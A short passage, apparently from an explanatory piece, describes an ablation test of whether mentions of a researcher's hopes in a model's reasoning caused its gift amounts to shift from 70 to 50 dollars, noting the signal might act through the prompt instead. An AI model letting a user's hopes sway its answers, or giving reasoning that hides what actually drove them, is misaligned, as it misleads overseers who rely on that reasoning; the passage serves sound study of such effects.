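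The researcher could test this more directly by deleting every mention of her hopes from the model's reasoning, having the model continue from the edited text, and comparing its gifts with those that follow the unedited version. If the gifts fell from 70 to 50 dollars, the deleted sentences probably affected them. If they stayed at 70, the signal might still have caused the shift, because the model could read it in the original prompt.
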